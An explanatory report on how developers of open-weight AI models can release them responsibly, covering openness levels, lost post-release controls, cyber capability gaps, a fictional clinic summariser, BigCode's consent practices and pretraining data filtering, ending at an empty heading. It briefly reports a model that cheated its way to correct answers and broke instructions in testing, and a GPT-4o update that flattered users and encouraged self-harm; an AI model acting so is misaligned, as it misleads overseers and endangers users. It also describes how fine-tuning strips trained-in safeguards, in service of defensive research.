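# How developers of open AI systems can make them work as intended and limit harm

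## What open AI systems are and what changes once they are public

An open AI system is a model, usually with some software around it, that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. The best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead run on servers their makers control. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet but never get a copy of the model. Open models range from speech recognisers for a single language to general-purpose systems close to the best in the world. The developer of an open system decides what it is for, what data goes into it, how to train and test it, and on what terms to release it, but loses most means of intervening after release.

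### From a training run to an app

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it. During training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. When training ends, the weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and a program to run them has a working copy of the model.

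The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed and released Kimi K3.1 Pro in a typical way. It started with Kimi K3, which it had released in July 2026, and fine-tuned it, meaning that it trained the finished model further on new examples. The resulting model, announced on 23 October, has about three trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). For twelve days, people could use it only through online access. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed the launch-day prices as $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, as *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported. Hugging Face is a model platform, a site where people publish and download models; ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart.

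*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that people who have a model's files may still be unable to use them. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of graphics memory and needs at least eight top-end chips, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. At the same precision, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill some 3,000 gigabytes. So most people who want a model of that size go to a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. One host alone, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). An app maker connects to the host, adds instructions and an interface, and offers the product to users who may never learn which model it runs on.

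Other people change the weights before using them. They might fine-tune the model on medical notes, merge it with another model, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. They often upload the resulting derivative back to a platform under a new name, where somebody else may alter it again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these chains of changes often cross national borders, that any participant can slip in a harmful behaviour, and that it is then hard to say who is accountable.

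### Degrees of openness

Several levels of openness lie between a secret model and a fully public one. The table follows the scale in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| What the developer makes available | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct use | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app | Use the model inside that app | Midjourney v7 |
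| A programming interface | Build products on the model and, with some models, fine-tune it on the provider's servers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | All of this, for any purpose | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

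"Open source" has a stricter meaning than everyday usage suggests. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in 2024. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it without asking permission. To exercise those freedoms, they must also get the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". The data itself need not be public, and *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* acknowledges that law and ethics rule out distributing some raw data. But the developer must describe all the training data, including any part that cannot be shared, and say where to get the parts that are public or for sale.

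The definition requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose", so it excludes models whose developers restrict use as a precaution. BLOOM's makers published its weights, data and code, which lets outsiders inspect nearly everything about it, but the model doesn't meet the definition because its licence forbids certain uses.

The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues published in 2024, sorts models into three classes based on which components the developer has released under open licences. The Open Source AI Definition, by contrast, is pass or fail. An "Open Model" comes with its architecture, final weights and basic documentation. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, testing and running the model. "Open Science" adds the datasets and the intermediate versions saved during training, so that others can reproduce the work.

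Most models called "open source" are only open-weight. Their developers withhold the training code and data, and some also attach restrictive licences. Meta did both with Llama. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Users can change how such a model behaves, but they cannot look up what it was trained on or rebuild it without a flaw that came from the data. A Swiss public consortium went further and released the weights, data and training code for a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

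### Failure and misuse

An AI system can go wrong in two ways: it fails at its purpose, or somebody uses it for harm.

An open model can fail at its intended task even when nobody misuses it. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 41% on a test of finding several items hidden in a million-token text, while Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. Anyone who used DeepSeek V4-Pro to search a very long case file would probably get an incomplete answer, with no sign that anything was missing. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached correct answers by cheating and violated instructions when the security firm Irregular tested it.

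The worst documented misuse involves images. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite 2024 findings by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get such material off the internet. People fine-tune the models for this purpose and share them. The evidence for text models is less direct. There are thousands of derivatives whose makers tried to disable the original safeguards, and researchers have identified some tuned specifically for malicious tasks. But the number of derivatives doesn't measure harm, because a model that never refuses may be used by a crime novelist or a security tester as well as a fraudster. Nobody can monitor how downloaded copies are used, so nobody knows how much of the use is malicious.

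### What people gain from open models

Open models can be both useful and misused because users hold the weights. Te reo Māori, the Māori language, has almost no commercial market, but a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for it under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. These examples come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, but the same economics apply elsewhere. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, while adapting a published one to a neglected language or to legal drafting takes a small fraction of the data and computing power.

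Open models also offer privacy, because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no records to an outside company. The provider cannot alter the model or switch it off, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an advantage in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. This permanence makes a dangerous release so serious, but it also gives a clinic that has spent a year validating one version a reason to choose an open model.

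Open models help researchers because some safety work requires looking inside the model. AISI does some of its transparency research on open weights, and the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 let independent groups study a model close to the frontier. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed. Defenders can also use the models. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

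Open models can also cost less to use. One long run of an AISI hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight. That ranking excludes everyone who buys directly from a closed provider, so it is weak evidence about the whole market. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle more often than any other.

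### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its online service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to go back to the previous version because it ran the model itself. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better one and asked everybody to switch.

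The developer of a public model loses five things that the operator of an online service has:

- It cannot recall the model. A platform can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but copies elsewhere go on working.
- It cannot monitor use. An online service can search its logs for signs of abuse, whereas a copy on a private machine sends nothing back.
- It cannot choose its users. There is no account to verify, limit or ban.
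- It cannot enforce updates. Each host, app maker and individual decides whether to install a fix, and derivatives may carry the old flaw for years.
- It cannot keep added safeguards in place. A safety classifier, a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of the main one, works on the developer's own servers because users cannot reach it. In a download it is one more component to delete.

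Safeguards trained into a model's weights are harder to remove than a separate filter, but Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them. If they are right, developers can only make removal take more work.

GPT-4o's fault was that it failed to work as intended, and no misuse was involved. The list matters as much to a small project whose medical model turns out to give wrong doses as to a laboratory worried about hackers.

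The contrast between open and closed models is easy to overstate. Clever prompts can get harmful answers out of closed models too. A developer that also sells online access to its open model keeps all five controls over that service. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, so much of the use of those models probably goes through hosts, who can monitor and block customers. But the developer can't make hosts do this, and a determined user can avoid them by renting machines.

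### How far open models trail closed ones

The risk a developer takes by giving up these controls depends on what the model can do. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they are months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

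Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the rest of that lag has built up since, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

How open models compare with closed ones also depends heavily on the test. Willison recorded that Kimi K3.1 Pro entered another index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, in October ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. But when the research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind that closed models handled best, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch published those results on the day Moonshot announced K3.1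 Pro, so its tests did not include the newest open model.

For hacking skills, which worry governments most, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on only a few simulations, which have no active defenders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, the February model that AISI had used for the four-month figure.

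Later measurements show a similar gap between open and closed models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In October, Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model on cyber and put it six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The newest estimate, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), finds that the gap has "broadly held" while open models have become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June 2026 on three new and better-defended simulated networks.

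AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar skills are available to everyone without the safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, so defenders had about five months.

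## Deciding what the system is for and building it with others

The developer of an open model has to decide more about its purpose in advance than the operator of an online service does, because strangers will download the files and judge for themselves what the model is good for. The operator of an online service can start with a loose idea of its purpose, watch what people do with it, and adjust it.

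### From a purpose to requirements

A statement of purpose such as "summarising medical text" is too vague to test. A usable one names the people who will use the system, what they will do with its output, the languages and conditions they work in, the errors that count as failure, and the uses the developer does not support. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that certifies open technology for development, requires developers to document much of this before it recognises an AI system. According to *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), they must state the system's intended users, main uses, out-of-scope applications and known weaknesses.

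Each of these answers leads to a decision. The users are the right people to judge the output, and their equipment limits the size of the model. The developer needs a test for every serious error. The out-of-scope list shows honest users where the developer's testing ended, though it can't stop anyone from using the system in those ways. Whether the system is worth building can depend on language. A government official interviewed for a UN study in 2025 called AI without Khmer useless to Cambodians.

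### An invented example: clinic notes in Swahili

The following project and all its numbers are fictional. A small team in Tanzania wants to build a model that summarises clinic notes in Swahili. The team begins by watching nurses at work. A nurse taking over a shift has about two minutes per patient to read notes that colleagues typed in a hurry. The notes are in Swahili mixed with English drug names and home-made abbreviations. The clinic has one laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and an internet connection that often fails.

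So the model must write a five-line summary in Swahili, handle mixed language and run offline. A model with four billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 2 gigabytes and fits on the laptop. The nurses rank a wrong dose as the worst error, followed by an omitted allergy or pregnancy, then a finding the model made up. They will accept clumsy sentences. The team rules out diagnosis, treatment advice, notes in other languages, and summaries for insurers or courts.

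The team bases the pass mark for allergies on how nurses perform without the model. In a trial, nurses who skimmed the full notes missed 4% of recorded allergies. The team writes 300 test notes, each recording one allergy. A model with the same 4% error rate would miss 12 on average and would have less than a 5% chance of missing six or fewer, so the team sets the limit at six misses.

For doses, the team first aims for an error rate below 0.5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.005, that chance falls below 5% at 598 notes, so the model would have to summarize about 600 notes without a dose error. But at an error rate of 0.5%, a clinic that sees 40 patients a day could still get a wrong dose every five days. The team decides that this is too many and changes the design so that the model is not allowed to write doses. Instead,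 ordinary code copies the medication lines from the note and displays them unchanged below the summary.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Doses are correct | A script compares the displayed medication lines with 600 notes | Every line identical; no dose in the model's own text |
| Allergies and pregnancies appear | Two nurses check 300 notes that each record one | At most 6 missing |
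| Nothing is made up | Two nurses check 300 other notes for unsupported statements | At most 1 summary with an invention |
| Mixed language works | The allergy test again, on 300 notes full of English abbreviations | At most 6 missing |
| The model stays within its purpose | 100 requests for a diagnosis or treatment | No advice given |
| It runs at the clinic | 100 summaries by the compressed model on the clinic's laptop, offline | At least 95 finished within 30 seconds |
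| It helps | Nurses handle matched cases with summaries and with full notes | Less time, no more mistakes |

The abbreviation test needs its own pass mark because a model can do badly on abbreviations and still have a high average. If one note in ten is full of abbreviations and the model gets half of those notes wrong, it can still score 95% overall.

The team then decides what to publish. Other clinics need the weights, the code that runs the model and the fine-tuning code to use the model offline and adapt it to their own abbreviations. To check the results, outsiders need the scoring code and the test notes, which are safe to publish because nurses wrote them about imaginary patients. The team keeps the real training notes private, but publishes a description of how it collected them and the code that removed names. It has to remove the names before training, because a model can repeat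 passages it has learned and anyone with the weights can try to extract them.

### Choosing which parts to open

The fictional team opened each part for a reason. Real developers and researchers proposed this approach in 2024, after Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people that February for the Columbia Convening. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) presents the result. It lists fifteen goals that openness can serve, including reproducible research, lower procurement costs, independence from a single vendor, and recourse for people harmed by an automated decision. It then divides an AI system into its parts and describes what people gain when a developer opens each one.

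When training data is open, researchers can search it for bias and hate speech. Intermediate versions of a model saved during training mostly help scientists who study how models learn. People can compare test results fairly only if developers publish the exact text of their prompts, because spacing, punctuation and capital letters can noticeably change a model's score.

Some goals require opening several parts of a system at once. Marda (2024) notes in *Technical Readout* that reproducing research may take the code, data and weights together. A developer who advertises reproducibility but publishes only the weights has not released enough. Opening everything can also work against a goal such as privacy, which Basdevant and colleagues say needs particular care with health data.

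Developers have good reason to start from goals. When Stanford researchers scored developers on 100 transparency indicators in 2023, the open-model research group EleutherAI objected that scores can turn transparency into an end in itself, rather than a means to goals such as accountability. But the Convening didn't produce a rule for getting from a goal to a list of parts. Participants asked for a guide to doing this, which Marda lists as future work. Marda also points out that developers often have less choice than the framework implies, since cost or legal sensitivity may keep data closed.

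### BigCode: building with the people whose work goes in

The clinic team could ask a handful of clinics for permission to use their notes, but a developer who trains on work by vast numbers of strangers can't ask them all. BigCode, a project to build open models that write computer code, left the fullest record of an attempt to deal with this problem. The project began in September 2022 and released its main model, StarCoder, in May 2023. Newer coding models have long since overtaken StarCoder, but BigCode's methods for handling other people's work are less dated.

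Hugging Face and the business-software company ServiceNow led BigCode and invited outside researchers to join. They wanted to match a coding model that OpenAI offered only online. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that their model, StarCoder, with 15.5 billion weights, equalled or beat OpenAI's on a range of coding tests. A governance card is a public account of who made a project's decisions, how they made them, and what the project cost.

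ServiceNow's staff copied 5.28 billion files from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They kept the code that had permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. Legal specialists helped them identify 193 of these licences. Filtering by licence and removing duplicates and oversized files cut the data from roughly 100 terabytes to 6.4. BigCode published the result, which covers 358 programming languages, as The Stack.

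The team took an open licence as a sign that the author was willing to have the work reused. Because a model cannot reliably credit the authors it learned from, the team also chose to keep only licences without an attribution clause. Attribution was still not fully resolved, since the terms of The Stack required downloaders to honour attribution clauses where they applied.

Many programmers had chosen their licences before anyone trained models on code, so BigCode let them withdraw their work from The Stack, its collection of code for training. They could search for their code with a tool called Am I in The Stack and request its removal in two clicks. The system checked that the request came from the GitHub account that owned the code, and BigCode left that code out of later versions.

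By the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data, 44 people had opted out. This is poor evidence that everyone else agreed, because authors could opt out only if they knew the collection existed. BigCode members also held interviews and workshops in early 2023 with 50 people, mainly researchers and engineers from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their code, and nobody interviewed wanted to withdraw it, but they valued knowing about it and having the choice. Among those who opted out, some thought BigCode should have asked first or that unpaid use was unfair. Others worried about legal liability or thought their code was too bad to learn from.

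The opt-out had limits that any similar scheme will share. Open licences let people copy code into their own repositories, and those copies stayed in The Stack after the original author opted out. Others had downloaded the collection 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. Its terms required them to switch to the newest version, but BigCode could hardly check thousands of private machines. Hughes and colleagues say that removing one person's work from a finished model was an unsolved technical problem, so opting out worked only if the author did it before training.

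**Removing personal data.** Programmers sometimes leave passwords, access keys and email addresses in their code, and a model trained on it might reproduce them. Existing detection software was not good enough, so BigCode built its own. It hired 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal information in 12,000 code samples, at a wage worth at least $16.50 an hour in US purchasing power. The team trained a detection model on these labels, used it to find names, email addresses, internet addresses, keys and passwords, and masked them before training StarCoder.

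The detector had an F1 score of 90%, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that were private) with recall (the share of private items it found). If both were 90%, the detector would have missed one private item in ten. Over terabytes of code that is a lot of items, though far fewer than with no masking.

BigCode also released tools that search The Stack for a piece of generated code. One quickly checks whether the code appeared in the training data. Another searches the full text and returns the likely source, so that the user can credit its author and follow the licence. This requires the training data to be public and the user to run the search.

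**Making decisions.** Anyone accepted into BigCode could join a working group or propose a new one. The groups made most technical decisions. Disputes went to the group's leader and, as a last resort, to a steering committee led by one person from each company. The committee chose a licence for StarCoder that bars certain harmful uses.

### What fully open projects do now

Several projects now apply the same openness to general-purpose language models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, started its Olmo series in February 2024 with the complete training data, code, training logs and more than 500 intermediate versions. The technical lead of the Swiss public model Apertus still counts Olmo among the projects that share everything, along with Apertus itself, K2 from the United Arab Emirates, two European projects and Singapore's SEA-LION (Schlag, 2026).

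Apertus, released in 2025, handles consent at the level of websites. Its developers used only publicly available data, filtered out material from sites that had opted out, and removed personal information, according to IDM's *Swiss Open Source AI Targets Compliance*. Software can apply these opt-outs automatically to far more pages than BigCode could cover with individual requests. Both methods use data unless someone opts out. BigCode let the owner of each repository decide, but with Apertus the choice belongs to whoever runs the site, so a person who posts on someone else's forum has no say.

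Schlag criticises other developers for being opaque about their data, using illegal data and neglecting many languages. As the builder of a competing model, Schlag has an interest in the comparison, but the point about opacity is sound, because outsiders can check whether an excluded site is really absent only if the developer publishes the data. Developers who control their data can also leave out dangerous material, though this serves a different purpose from respecting consent.

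### When an AI system counts as a public good

Developers who want outside recognition that their system serves the public can seek it from the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which recognises open software, data, content and, since May 2025, AI systems. Its standard has nine requirements, including an open licence, clear ownership, respect for privacy and relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. An AI system must also come with open code, open weights and all the data its developers used to train, validate and test it.

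Another requirement is "do no harm by design". Mirón Torres, the Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that developers have to show how they considered risk while building the system and what they did about any harm they identified. They must cover at least these subjects:

- the system's effect on people, especially vulnerable groups, and how the developer involved those affected
- bias and fairness
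- possible misuse, ethical problems and guardrails
- accuracy, security and human oversight
- how users learn what the system does and why

The Alliance's published minimum doesn't set a score that a system must reach. A developer could meet the requirement by candidly reporting a weak result, so it is more useful for identifying developers who never looked for harm than for certifying that a system is safe. Recognition lasts a year, after which the Alliance reviews the system again.

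In June 2026 the United Nations University published an assessment of this approach, which appeared again as a research paper in July. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines the concept and the standard through a literature review, interviews with 21 specialists and a survey of 37. It does not test any AI systems. The Asian Development Bank commissioned the work.

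The main finding is that openness and public benefit are different. A hospital may be free to download a system but lack the staff to check it and the local-language data to adapt it. Survey respondents rated free access highest of all attributes, at 4.70 out of 5, and being free of charge lowest, at 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated being free of charge at 4.46, against 3.79 elsewhere. With 37 respondents, these differences are only suggestive.

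Stinckwich and colleagues also argue that a developer's evidence at release can't cover harms that arise later, when someone else adapts the system or uses it in a public service. They recommend a published map of who is responsible for data, updates, incidents and complaints, and ways for affected people to seek redress. For systems used in public services, they want evidence of testing in the local language and setting.

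Very few AI systems have met the standard. The foreword to the assessment puts the number at zero, but the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three among its 243 entries in July 2026. A major reason is that the standard requires open training data. The Alliance's own expert group had recommended a looser rule, under which developers would publish as much data as possible and offer samples, synthetic data or controlled access where they could not publish it. Stinckwich and colleagues likewise want systems that rely on sensitive data to have a way to qualify, through institutions that control who may see the data and on what conditions.

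The Alliance has so far refused. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) argue that open training data gives the other requirements their meaning, including the one on harm. They concede that the rule excludes some useful systems. The Alliance is reviewing the rule.

The Swahili project would be one of those systems. It might qualify as open source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which accepts a full description of data that the developer can't share. It would fail the Alliance's standard because the patients' notes stay private. The team could train only on invented notes and publish them all, but the model might then be worse at reading notes written by real nurses. For a clinical tool, the gain in openness would not justify more missed allergies. The Alliance's rule makes more sense for systems whose developers have no duty to keep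 the data confidential.

### What collaboration costs and who takes part

BigCode was expensive despite being open. Volunteers added expertise and scrutiny, but the project still needed sponsors with computing clusters. Training the base version of StarCoder took 320,256 chip-hours, or about 26 days on 512 high-end chips. The two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees for the length of the project, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave at least as much time. The crowd workers who labelled personal data received $39,000, and the firm that supplied them waived its fees.

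BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries, but 222 were in the United States and 383, more than half, were in the top five countries. Formal membership normally required a professional research background, which excluded many of the programmers whose code was in The Stack. Those programmers could opt out or send feedback, but they had little part in deciding how the project used their work.

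The UN study has a similar gap. Its survey put citizen representation at the centre of good governance, but the respondents were specialists. All the interviews were in English. Of the twenty interviewees the researchers list individually, eleven came from developed countries, seven from developing ones, and two worked across both. Stinckwich and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem, warning of "participation-washing", where a project consults people without giving them real influence.

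Local users can find it harder to keep their influence over an open system as it grows. DHIS2, an open health-information system that ministries use in more than 70 countries, had to become more general to serve them all. Stinckwich and colleagues cite research which found that this generality can work against users in particular places, and that donors' priorities can drown out those of remote communities.

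Open systems also need maintenance, and few people do it. Volunteers often work for reputation, contacts or paid support contracts, all of which depend on users knowing who they are. A 2026 economic model by Koren and colleagues, which the UN study discusses, suggests that AI coding agents could weaken this arrangement, because they assemble open software without their users dealing with its maintainers. This result is theoretical, but if it proved right, small public-interest projects would be least able to cope.

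The main cost to plan for in the Swahili project is the nurses' time. If two nurses each spend three minutes on each of the 900 notes that need human checking, they will work 90 hours in total. The team has to pay for those hours again whenever it changes the model.

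## Training choices that remain in the weights

The fictional clinic team uses ordinary code outside the model to keep wrong doses off the screen. Anyone could delete that code, but nurses have no reason to. Somebody who wants help with a weapon would delete it, so a safeguard against deliberate misuse is included in every copy of the model only if developers train it into the weights.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on general text, often trillions of tokens, and the model acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it on chosen examples to shape how it responds. Safeguards added in the two stages differ greatly in tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to remove them from the weights.

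### Refusals and missing knowledge

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. The model learns when to withhold an answer but keeps the knowledge behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Further fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could do this to the gpt-oss models.

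Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can erode a model's safeguards. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may end up with one that refuses less.

A little training can change a model's general habit of refusing requests. Teaching it a technical subject it never learned is harder, because the subject consists of thousands of separate facts, and someone has to find text that contains them and train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that finding good text may be the main obstacle. They used a fairly harmless collection of biology papers as a stand-in for dangerous material. That collection is part of a set of datasets and tests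 that cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous text would probably require rarer expertise.

### Filtering the training data

To keep a model from learning about a subject, the developer removes documents about it before pretraining. People can't read hundreds of millions of documents, and having a good AI model read them all is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, therefore used two checks, the second more expensive than the first.

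The first screen was a word search, which used little compute. The team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and kept 6,178 of the terms. A simple program then looked for these terms in every document. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to raise suspicion, so they passed without further review.

A word search cannot distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a food hygiene leaflet that mentions pathogens. So the team trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents and used it to estimate how likely each flagged document was to contain hazardous material. They removed the documents that scored above a set threshold.

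The developer then trains the model on the remaining data. Ideally, it also trains an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered collection, because it needs that comparison to tell what the filter changed. It tests both models on the removed subject, on closely related subjects such as ordinary biology, where unwanted damage is most likely, and on unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may find out only at the end of a long training run that the filter was bad, and have to start again.

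To illustrate what the second check adds, suppose a developer has 1 billion documents, of which 1 million (0.1%) are hazardous. The first screen catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 950,000 hazardous documents and about 20 million harmless ones, and misses 50,000 hazardous ones. The screen is right about most documents, but under 5% of those it flags are hazardous, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1.

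Suppose the second check recognises 98% of the hazardous documents that reach it and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. The last column of the table shows the results when the same check follows a broader screen, which catches 99% of hazardous documents but wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones.

| | Screen alone | Screen and second check | Looser screen and second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the second check examines | None | 20.9 million | 80.9 million |
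| Hazardous documents left in | 50,000 | 69,000 | 29,800 |
| Harmless documents lost | 20 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Hazardous share of what the developer removes | 4.5% | 48% | 20% |

The second check saves 19 million harmless documents from removal but lets 19,000 more hazardous ones through. Careful reading is practical at this stage because the second check examines only 2% of the collection. But it can't catch the 50,000 hazardous documents that the first screen missed, because it never receives them. A developer who worries most about hazardous documents staying in the collection should therefore set the first screen to flag more documents and accept more work for the second check.

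O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms in order to miss fewer hazardous documents. In a test set rich in biology papers, their word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Researchers don't yet know how many missed hazardous documents are enough for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each example, in which case they would need stricter filters.

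### How well filtering has worked

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of filtering in a language model. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Applying both checks throughout added 0.83% to the computation used for training. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second check and discarded everything the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

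The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but related to the knowledge behind biological weapons. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a harder format, where a model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

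O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards in the same comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

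The team's main comparison showed no loss in unrelated abilities, but a more detailed one showed that the strict filter lowered the average score on general tests by less than one percentage point. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, so the experiment can't show how much ability a leading model would lose.

Training on 300 million tokens doesn't take much computing power either. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run one could continue for longer at little extra cost. The scarcity of good training text gives more protection, though less against an organisation with its own experts and data than against a lone novice.

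Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a dangerous passage can sit inside a harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost no noticeable ability outside medicine and biology.

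Developers can filter a subject out of a model's training data and still teach the model to refuse questions about it, but the filtering method affects how well the refusals work. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, to test the objection that a model can't refuse questions about a subject it doesn't recognise. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

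### Where filtering falls short

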